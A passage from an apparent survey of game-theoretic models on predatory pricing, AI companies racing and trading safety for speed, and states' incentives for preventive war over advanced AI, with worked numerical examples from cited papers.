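| Follower's chance of leaving each period while it has no sales | 22% | 0% |
| Average price in the long run | 8.26 | 5.24 |

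In the aggressive equilibrium, each firm would pay the first customer almost 35 to take its product. The firm that wins this customer becomes the leader and then prices so low that the follower struggles to make its first sale. The follower has most likely left by the fourth period, when the leader raises its price from 0.80 to 8.62. In the accommodating equilibrium, the follower catches up and both firms stay.

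The two equilibria differ only in what the firms expect. If they expect a price war to drive the follower out, they have reason to charge prices low enough to do so. Besanko and colleagues found as many as 221 equilibria for some settings, so two industries with the same gain from exit could behave very differently.

Their 2019 paper shows that two new firms price low mainly to build their own advantage, but once one gets ahead, it prices low mainly to deny the follower a sale. In the aggressive equilibrium, even a leader with nothing left to learn from another sale charges 1.24 for a product that costs it 3.25. Denying the follower that sale is worth about 42 to the leader, compared with only about 3 in the accommodating equilibrium, where the follower never leaves.

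Of the 42, only about 6 comes from the immediate effect on the follower's chance of leaving. The rest comes from keeping the follower weak, which is valuable partly because a weak follower may leave later. This makes it hard to tell whether the leader is hoping the follower will leave or fearing that it will be overtaken. A follower that makes its first sale is a stronger competitor and no longer likely to leave, so the leader has both reasons to prevent that sale.

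The follower also sells below cost, to survive and gain experience. When the leader has made three sales and charges 0.80 against a cost of 5.63, the follower charges 4.41 against a cost of 10. Under a test that treats any sacrifice of current profit as predatory, the weaker firm would therefore be guilty as well as the stronger one.

To measure how much these motives matter, Besanko and colleagues forced the simulated firms to ignore them when setting prices. The broadest of their three rules made firms maximise current profit alone, the second made them ignore the value of denying the rival a sale, and the narrowest made them ignore only the immediate effect on the rival's chance of leaving. The table gives averages over many combinations of learning speed and product similarity. The first column covers only the combinations with more than one equilibrium.

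| What firms must ignore | Equilibria eliminated | Long-run price | Long-run consumer benefit per period | Total consumer benefit, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 6.71 | 4.57 | 124 |
| All future effects | 98% | 5.92 | 5.41 | 70 |
| Denying the rival | 96% | 5.89 | 5.46 | 121 |
| Immediate effect on exit | 49% | 6.43 | 4.88 | 122 |

The broadest rule removes almost every aggressive equilibrium and lowers prices in the long run, but consumers lose 43 percent of their total benefit because they miss out on the steep early discounts that firms offer while competing to become the leader. The second rule removes nearly as many equilibria but reduces consumers' benefit by only about 2 percent, because firms can still cut prices to learn. These figures are averages, and the effects vary widely. Even the narrowest rule tends to help at one learning speed and do harm at a slightly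 faster one.

The model also supports one prediction of the payoff explanation, that aggression should fall when exit is impossible. If firms always have to pay to leave, none do, and the aggressive equilibria disappear. These equilibria are more common when learning is fast, the products are similar and leaving pays well. Besanko and colleagues expect the motive for aggression to weaken when there are more than two firms, because one firm would bear the cost of a price war while all the survivors benefited.

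### Predation by learning algorithms

*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to study a market with three firms. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. In each of four rounds, a firm with demand D and unit cost c chooses a price p, sells D − p units and earns (p − c)(D − p). If its price is below the average of the three, its demand rises by the difference in the next round, and if its price is above the average, its demand falls. A firm whose demand drops below its unit cost must leave for good, and its customers go to the survivors.

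All three firms start with a demand of 1. Two have unit costs of 0.8, and the third firm's cost varies from 0.42 to 0.95 in 60 steps. The experiment used two learning algorithms and two information settings. In one setting, firms saw every firm's demand, and in the other they knew only the round number. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 1,200 training runs of 20 million simulated games each. Each program's only goal was to maximize its own total profit, and no one told it to attack a rival.

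The researchers then checked whether the learned strategies were close to an equilibrium by searching for better replies. No firm could gain more than 0.032 by changing only its own strategy. For the third firm, when its costs were low, this gain was at most about 5 percent of what it could earn.

To measure predation, they compared each firm's profits with those in the equilibrium of the same market when nobody can leave:

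predatory incentive = extra profit from the exit onwards − profit given up before the exit.

The first term counts only rounds in which the firm earned more than in the comparison market, and the second counts only rounds in which it earned less. A positive result means the firm's gains exceeded its sacrifice. If no rival leaves, the measure is zero. Because costs are the same in both markets, a price that is low only because costs are low does not count as a sacrifice.

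Four patterns emerged as the third firm's cost rose.

| Pattern | Third firm's cost | Who leaves | Predatory incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Far below its rivals' | Both rivals | Large for the third firm |
| Predation | Clearly below | One rival | Smaller but positive, for the rivals as well |
| Competition | Closer to its rivals' | Nobody | Zero |
| Marginalisation | Far above | The third firm | Positive for its two rivals |

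When the third firm's cost was 0.51, for example, it began by pricing close to that cost and pushed out one rival by the third round. It and the remaining rival then raised their prices. The same four patterns appeared with both algorithms and in both information settings.

This supports the payoff explanation and applies directly to the stronger side. Firms left only when the cost gap was large enough, and those that left always had higher costs. But a wider gap makes a rival easier to force out and also changes what its exit is worth, so the experiment doesn't show which effect matters more. The measure can also be positive for a firm that did little to cause the exit. In the predation pattern, the surviving high-cost rival also benefits, which is the free-riding that Besanko and colleagues expect in markets with more than two firms.

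No firm in this market could sell below its own cost, so firms could prey on rivals only by giving up profit, which counts as predation under Ordover and Willig's definition. Consumers sometimes gained overall, because they saved more from the early price cuts than they lost from the later increases. Total welfare could also rise when inefficient firms left. These benefits shrank as the lowest-cost firm's advantage grew and it could establish a monopoly sooner.

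### Whether buying the rival is cheaper

The best-known sceptic is McGee (1958), whose *Predatory Price Cutting* re-examined the 1911 antitrust case against the oil company Standard Oil. He argued that a firm that wants a rival gone should buy it, since monopoly profits then begin at once and nobody has to lose money first. In the example above, buying the rival today brings in 8 a period, worth 160 in total before the purchase price. A price war that is certain to succeed brings in 130 and costs 37, leaving 93. Buying is therefore better at any price below 67, or below 132 if the price war has only an even chance of success.

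McGee also stressed that the firm with more customers loses more in a price war, and that it must serve any new customers the low price attracts. Its rivals could shut down temporarily and reopen when prices recovered. Even if they went bankrupt, someone could buy their factories cheaply and start again. McGee considered skilled managers and engineers even harder to eliminate, and thought it better to hire them or give them a share of the business than to fight them. In AI, too, a failed company's researchers can join or found another company. If the failed company has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), others can keep using them.

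*Algorithmic Predation* rules out most of these responses by assuming that a firm can't borrow, sell itself, close temporarily or return. The paper shows that predation can be profitable when exit is permanent. McGee could accept that result and still deny that real exits are permanent.

Bolton and colleagues dispute McGee's argument. Investors may not keep funding a rival if they can't tell why its results are poor. A dominant firm also doesn't have to cut its price everywhere. Match monopolies in Canada and Britain sold special "fighting brands" only in a new competitor's area and withdrew them once it had left or sold out. A price war may also make the rival cheaper to buy. American Tobacco secretly controlled supposedly independent companies that undercut its rivals until they sold at depressed prices. McGee had doubted that temporary losses would lower a company's value much, but a reputation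 for fighting could also lower the price of the next target. Buying rivals at generous prices, however, encourages people to start companies in order to sell them. McGee argued for buying rivals only where the law allowed such mergers.

*Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007) calls McGee's influence on American antitrust policy "astonishing". The historical record is less one-sided than that influence suggests. Roland Koller's 1969 study of 23 court cases with adequate records found that firms had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four. A later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. Bolton and colleagues think such counts are too low, because strong cases often settle and some victims sell out without suing. But price cuts that lead to a lawsuit are unusual, so neither study shows how often dominant firms use predation.

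### User data as a form of experience

An AI company with more users can collect more data on what people ask for and which answers they find useful, and may be able to train better models on it. If so, winning a customer is worth more than the fee, and losing one to a rival helps the rival improve. Both motives in the model of learning by doing would then apply. A leader might offer cheap or free access just to keep data from a follower, even after more data had stopped improving its own models.

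The comparison is weaker in other respects. In the model, selling is the only way to learn, whereas an AI company can also use public text, pay experts or generate training data with its own AI systems. It may also train on a competitor's outputs, in which case the leader's progress helps the follower. The model's customer buys one product per period, but people often use several AI systems and can give useful data to more than one company. Business customers may forbid training on their data. Better chips or software can also make an AI system cheaper to run, however many customers it has.

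User data may also become less useful as AI models change, while know-how in the economic model lasts forever. Losing that value doesn't necessarily make competition gentler, since Besanko and colleagues found in earlier work that firms price more aggressively when they can forget what they have learned.

The motive to deny a rival sales also depends on whether a low price takes customers from that rival. In the model of Besanko and colleagues, the motive disappears if firms choose how much to sell instead of setting prices. An AI company short of computing power may be in a similar position, because it can't serve the extra customers a lower price would attract.

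## Models of companies racing to build and deploy AI

In a price war, a company gives up profit to take customers from a rival. In a race to develop new technology, it may also give up safety to win a prize that neither side has yet. The dominant company in such a race is the incumbent, which already sells to the market, or the leader, which has the more advanced technology, or both. The theories treat these two advantages differently.

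### Whether the leader or the follower pushes harder

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist has more at stake than a rival trying to enter its market. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 a year, but each firm would earn 4 if the rival entered, which requires a certain patent. The monopolist would pay up to 6 a year for the patent to avoid falling from 10 to 4, while the rival would pay at most the 4 it would earn by entering. The monopolist would therefore win the bidding, and may never use the patent. The same result holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, which is usual because competition pushes prices down.

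The monopolist's 6 is the gain from a rival's exit (W − S), except that the rival has not yet entered. An incumbent that fears entry and one that hopes for exit seek the same profit, so the size of that profit can't show which motive the incumbent has.

Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983, for discoveries that come at an uncertain date and make the old product worthless. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year and whoever makes the discovery will earn 15. A discovery today would raise the incumbent's profit by 5 and a newcomer's by 15. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because its own discovery would end its existing sales sooner. This difference shrinks as the rival gets closer to succeeding. If the rival is sure to succeed tomorrow, the incumbent will lose its 10 anyway, so both have 15 at stake. A new AI model usually takes sales from its maker's previous one,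 so by this argument a comfortable incumbent should take its time and speed up when a rival is about to overtake it.

In papers from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several stages in which each side can see the other's progress. A follower that is far behind slows down or gives up because it knows the leader can respond to any burst of effort, and the leader can then relax. When luck also affects progress, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. The payoff explanation has some force here, because a leader gains from getting far enough ahead to discourage the follower, but after that it should ease off.

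A lead will discourage a follower only if the follower expects it to last. RAND describes two views on how long a lead would last in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. On one view, rivals catch up by investing and imitating, as they did with earlier technologies. On the other, AGI differs enough from those technologies that the leader could stay ahead permanently. A leader that holds the second view expects to gain much more from a short sprint.

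### Giving up safety for speed

Formal models of AI races largely go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013. Each competitor chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is the probability that no disaster follows. "Enmity", e, measures how much each competitor minds losing. At 0, a competitor doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, suggests that enmity may be low if the first-mover advantage is weak or if a disaster would damage the wider economy that companies depend on.

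Suppose both sides know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can safely choose

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead reduces this to 60 percent. Keeping the lead at 0.2 but lowering enmity to 0.4 reduces it to 50 percent.

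In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the competitors are unequal, and the leader is more reckless the closer the follower is. The leader would benefit if the follower dropped out, because it would then take every precaution. But cutting safety only keeps the leader in front and does nothing to make the follower leave, so its behaviour fits the fear of being overtaken better than the hope of driving a rival out. In the model, the danger can also rise with the number of competitors and with how much they know about each other's capabilities.

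*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

A simple contest shows why this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, which starts at 10. A monopolist is already certain to win, so extra speed can't improve its chance. If two firms have a speed of 5 each, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50 to about 54.5 percent, a gain of 4.5 points. With ten firms at a speed of 1 each, one more unit raises it from 10 to about 18 percent, a gain of 8 points. The small firm gains more because most of its added speed comes at the expense of others.

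Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if AGI is built. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose two firms are racing and AGI is worth 100 to the first to build it, but has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 120.

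| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −35 | −10 |
| Firm stays out | −60 | 0 |

If the rival races, the firm loses less by racing too, because it has a chance at the prize. If the rival stays out, the firm does better to stay out as well, since racing alone would bring −10 and staying out 0. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt. When the rival races, a more damaging disaster doesn't weaken the firm's reason to race. If the damage were 200 instead of 120, racing would bring −75 and staying out −100, and the difference would still be 25.

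*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the shared damage increases. The paper concludes that racing is the only rational strategy in this region when the winner takes nearly everything. In the simple table, staying out together is also an equilibrium, so the conclusion depends on whether firms have any way to reach that equilibrium. In the paper's model, well-designed liability would help by deterring firms from deploying unsafe systems.

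Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results concern how many firms there are and what resources each has, not which one is ahead. Each firm would be safer with fewer competitors. Speeding up doesn't remove them, but consolidation could, and in the model it sometimes improves welfare. A firm can also slow its rivals by convincingly committing to caution, whereas a player wins a game of Chicken by committing not to back down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, a hazard that falls partly on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest is about beating a rival, so a company can race hard without much interest in what happens to its competitors.

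### When companies would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause in principle if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. These statements don't commit either company to pausing, but they describe a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating only if the others cooperate too.

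In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the two men and ask how far companies with these preferences would race. In their model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. The hazard disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops first can keep selling what it has built.

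If a rival's technology stays fixed, it is worth a firm continuing to advance its own until the proportional gain in its future profits equals the hazard of losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh call the technology level at which two equally advanced firms reach this point the "frozen-rival" ceiling. The calculation is too optimistic, because a real rival would keep advancing too. Even so, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling if each firm sees at once when the other stops, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone.

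In one of their examples, progress enlarges the market at a rate of 30 percent per unit and also wins customers from the rival, which adds another 50 percent when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 20 percent and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit. After about 3.5 units it reaches 80 percent, which equals the combined gain from continuing. If the firms always split the market evenly, the gain would be only 30 percent and they would stop after 1 unit. Competition for customers can therefore carry a dangerous technology more than three times as far in this example.

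The ceiling no longer holds if each firm takes time to notice that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a risk of disaster so high that both firms should stop immediately. If time in their example is measured in years, the chance of disaster within the first year of racing is about 63 percent. The table shows the value of each course of action, in years of current profit, when a firm takes a month on average to notice that the other has stopped.

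| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm follows once it notices | 9.6 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival follows once it notices | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |

Since 9.6 is more than 9.1, each firm would rather stop second. The result is a war of attrition with a very small prize. Outlasting the rival brings about half a year's profit more than stopping first, while each month of both racing costs about 0.6, so holding out for long isn't worth it for either firm. In general, if firms notice quickly enough that a rival has stopped, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the same order as the average delay in noticing, so halving a short delay roughly halves the overshoot. In this example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years.

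A firm that outlasts its rival gets 9.6, less than the 10 it would get if both stopped together. Its gain from exit is negative, as in the table for the race to AGI. It holds out to avoid stopping first.

The prospects are much worse if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. This suspicion can keep both firms going, because a firm that stops alone loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster. In an ordinary war of attrition, the possibility of such a stubborn player can instead end the fight quickly, because the weaker side leaves. With the same numbers but an average delay of two years, there are three regions of trust.

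| Chance that the rival is rational | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms probably stop |

In the last region, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust increases. The limit is about 4 percent when each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational. The thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless in this example, so even a small chance that the rival will stop is worth pursuing.

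Noticing sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms show restraint. A firm that stops first loses less, but so does a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped. If a firm thinks its rival has an 8 percent chance of being rational, both can agree to stop together when the average delay in noticing a stop is more than about 2.3 years. With delays between 7 months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait, so neither stops. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

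The model can explain a race that neither firm wants, but because the two firms are identical, it cannot explain why a dominant firm would take more risks than a follower.

### A leader that can wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which one firm can be ahead. Firms can slow down, pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than a firm's maximum speed of development. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it persists, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

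Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the "racing" pattern, both firms always go as fast as they can. In the "pacing" pattern, the follower still races whenever it is behind, but the leader may pause or slow down and let it catch up. If the technology is not too far ahead of safety once the firms are level, they both hold back and then advance at the speed of safety research. The follower can race without adding to the danger, since only the leading technology creates risk. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide not to wait at all.

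Whether the leader restrains itself depends on how dangerous a race would be. In one example, if the effective hazard (a single number summarising the danger of racing from the safety threshold) is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects from the follower. Above 1, only pacing is an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the follower is a little behind. A leader that expects the follower to race regardless gets 0.345 per unit of current profit by racing at once and 0.340 by waiting for the follower and then racing, so it races at once, even though the gain is only about 1.5 percent. If it instead expects the follower to hold back too, it does better to slow down.

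In the model, if technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader races forever. If it paused, it would lose growth and its lead, and it would remain exposed to disaster for a long time while safety caught up. The leader may therefore be most aggressive when the world is already in the most danger. It races to protect the extra profit from being ahead rather than to remove the follower, which never leaves the market in this model.

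An observer could also mistake punishment for aggression. In some equilibria, both firms hold back because each threatens to race forever if the other speeds up. A leader that suddenly speeds up may be carrying out that threat. Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a company that can hide a new model can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

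*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and perhaps deploy it later. Nobody knows at first whether the systems are safe. A firm that deploys an unsafe system incurs liability and then withdraws it. If one firm deploys a safe system early and the other joins later, the first keeps more than half of the market, perhaps because it has better data from its users or because its customers find it inconvenient to switch.

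Suppose each system is 55 percent likely to be unsafe, the risks are partly correlated, and a period of testing would reveal any problem. Liability for an unsafe system equals the profit a safe one would earn in one period of monopoly. Deploying early then loses money on average, and the firms' combined profit is highest if both wait. The table uses the formulas of Choi and colleagues and gives payoffs as percentages of one period's monopoly profit. "Hold" means deploying early.

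| Market share the first mover keeps | Early alone (W) | Both wait (S) | Waits alone (L) | Both early (F) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 29 | 16 | 24 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 70% | 25 | 29 | 22 | 24 | Stag Hunt |
| 60% | 22 | 29 | 25 | 24 | Harmony |

When the first-mover advantage is large, each firm deploys early regardless of what the other does. When it is moderate, a firm deploys early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues describe as a race driven by the fear of missing out. When it is small, both firms wait.

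A firm deploys early to get the larger share of a market it may have to split, not to make its rival leave. Moving first helps only when both systems are safe and the rival stays. If the rival's system turns out to be unsafe, testing will keep it off the market, and the firm will have the whole market in the second period whether it was early or not. Correlated risks therefore make the race worse. When AI companies build their systems in similar ways, the safety of one makes it more likely that the other is safe too, so each expects to face a competitor later.

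The opposite failure occurs when testing is unreliable and everyone would learn from the first release. Suppose both systems carry exactly the same risk, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. Tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms deploy early, each earns 10 on the same scale. But if one waits while the other deploys, the firm that waits can see what happens and earns 16, while the other earns only 4. Both therefore wait and earn about 7 each, less than the 10 each would earn if both deployed early.

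Choi and colleagues identify a case in which the hope of a rival's exit makes firms less aggressive. If the risks are independent and moving first brings no advantage, a firm may hold back because its rival's early product will probably fail. The firm could then have the market to itself without having driven the rival out.

### An incumbent that has something to defend

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes competition between an incumbent that already sells an AI model and an entrant that will offer another one later. Their customer is a third company, which adapts a model for its own application. The incumbent chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to be, for example by publishing documentation, tools or the model's weights. Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But it also makes the entrant's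 model easier to adapt, because the customer can reuse some of the same knowledge and tools.

The customer also learns from experience. The more it uses the incumbent's model, the cheaper it becomes to keep adapting that model. In the main version of the theory, this experience doesn't help the customer adapt the entrant's model. In the second period, the customer stays with the incumbent if this experience is worth at least as much as the public knowledge it could use with the entrant's model.

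The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. The table uses one set of values from Xu and colleagues' paper, with a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strength of learning | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Customer later chooses | Incumbent's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | Incumbent | 8.1 |
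| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent earns what it can while it has no rival and then gives up the customer. When learning is somewhat stronger, the customer is worth keeping, and the incumbent keeps it by publishing much less. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent cuts its fee by 80 percent so that the customer will use the model heavily and become attached to it.

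This last strategy looks a lot like predation. The incumbent earns only 2.6 in the first period, when it could have earned 7.8, and makes up for it with 6.4 in the second. But that later profit comes from keeping a customer, and the entrant remains available throughout. With the same values and no entrant, the incumbent could earn about 22 over the two periods. It would therefore gain a great deal if the entrant left, but in this version of the model it can't make that happen.

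The low fee still depends on the incumbent's chance of shutting the entrant out of this customer's business. Xu and colleagues show that if a regulator required full openness, the incumbent could no longer keep the customer and would return to the high fee. The first-period harm can outweigh the later benefit of a model that is easier to replace. When the customer's experience is useful with either model, the incumbent has more trouble keeping the customer, and this net harm can disappear.

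Xu and colleagues also consider an entrant that has to pay to enter and sees the incumbent's binding prices before deciding whether to do so. The incumbent's best strategy can then change, because its prices affect whether it will have a rival.

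## Models of states racing and attacking

A company can try to get rid of a rival by undercutting it or buying it. A state can also use force, and no court will make either side keep its promises. The dominant actor here is either the state with more military power or the state that is ahead in AI. These may be different states, and their reasons to attack differ.

### Attacking before the balance of power shifts

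Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 a year. A war would give all of it to the winner but permanently destroy 10 percent of its value. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth 63 a year to A (70 percent of 90) and 27 to B. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 63 and 73. The prospect of owning everything is no reason for A to fight, because B can offer A more than a war would bring on average.

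The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fight in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. They may misjudge each other, because each has an incentive to bluff about its strength or resolve. Or they may know of a deal that both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it. This second reason, called the commitment problem, can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

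Suppose both states know that A's chance of winning will fall to 40 percent next year and stay there. Powell works out when such a shift leads to war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If A attacks now, it can expect 63 a year. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, B could get 54 a year by fighting (60 percent of 90), so B will never accept less, and A will get at most 46. The table gives the total value of each outcome when money a year away is worth 95 percent as much as money today.

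| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1,260 | 540 |
| Peace, with the best terms B can credibly offer | 974 | 1,026 |
| A permanent 65–35 split | 1,300 | 700 |

A attacks, although both states would be better off with the permanent split. B would promise to accept 35 a year if A would believe it. But A knows that B will demand more once it can get 54 by fighting.

If A is patient enough, it attacks whenever

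Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.27 and the right side 0.10. A fall of 10 percentage points would not be enough, and neither would a fall of 30 if war destroyed a quarter of the value. A must also care about the future. In this example it attacks only if next year's money is worth more than about 69 percent of this year's.

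Speed matters too, because peace depends on the size of the shift in each period. If A lost the same 30 points at three a year, B could compensate A along the way and the peace could last.

Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack by that rival. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doesn't think it produced the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

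He also suggests that a rising state can give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

Powell describes two other ways war can start. If striking first gives a large enough advantage, each state fears the other will use it. If war destroys 10 percent, no deal between patient states is safe when striking first rather than second raises the chance of victory by more than about 11 percentage points. A state may also find that one war costs less than paying forever for the forces that deter its rival. This second motive is close to the gain from exit, since the state benefits from no longer having a rival to guard against.

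### Which state would attack in an AI race

A state that is ahead in AI can expect its power to grow, so the motive for preventive war lies mainly with the follower. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only in special cases, where its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they can still win. If that argument is right, a leader may be in more danger of attack when its lead is obvious than when the race is close.

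Like B in the example, the leader then needs to make a believable promise about how it will use power it doesn't yet have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage. Such a commitment would be hard to make if the adversaries were sure that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them. If they are unsure, an imperfect commitment may be enough to keep them from starting a war out of fear.

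Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to destroy the rival's AI programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to do so if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

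In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear power in one strike or build a perfect defence. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other delivery methods. In terms of Powell's condition, nuclear weapons would then keep Δ small and d very large, and neither side would have a reason to attack. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same reason to strike as one that is right.

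The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and states to cut corners. A fast, open race would reduce the misjudgements that Kreps fears, but it would also produce the sudden shifts in power that lead to war in Powell's model even without misjudgement.

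*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence of how officials might react. It describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The participants formed this belief themselves, so a generally hawkish outlook could explain both the belief and the advice.

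### When a follower gambles on unsafe technology

A state that falls behind can also take more risks with its own technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A more powerful version improves its chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the two states, measured as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

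In a simplified case, suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 14 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Compared with waiting, deploying raises its payoff by e in 14 cases out of 100 and lowers it by 1 − e in 11, so it deploys if e is above 0.44. If worse technology cut its chance of winning to 2 percent, it would deploy only if e were above about 0.85. In the full model, a follower that waits may also catch up, which gives it another reason to wait.

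The table shows the pattern that Stafford and colleagues find under a range of conditions, assuming that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

| Enmity | Follower with weak technology | Follower with capable technology |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Both sides wait until the technology is safe | Both sides wait until the technology is safe |
| Moderate | Follower waits unless it catches up | Follower waits unless it catches up |
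| High | Follower waits unless it catches up | Follower gambles |

In the bottom right corner, the danger falls if the follower catches up, because the follower can then get the same performance from a safer version. Where the follower waits, catching up increases the danger because both sides then deploy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader always becomes more reckless as its rival gets closer.

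The leader may also take more risks when it faces a capable and desperate follower, because it wants to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this motive to preventive attack. When they changed the model so that a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, this motive disappeared, but both sides still took risks because they feared losing.

In this model, safety research can increase the overall chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.3, neither side deploys while one is behind if deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both sides to deploy, making a disaster more likely than before. Reducing enmity never increases that chance.

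Neither side can withdraw from this race, so the model can't show what a leader would risk to make its rival give up. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if the follower could quit, both sides would cut the most corners when it was about to. That would fit the payoff explanation, but they haven't modelled a race in which the follower can quit.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Nuclear weapons deter partly because a war would be so terrible. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of advanced AI doesn't deter in the same way. The state that deploys first can expect

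(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

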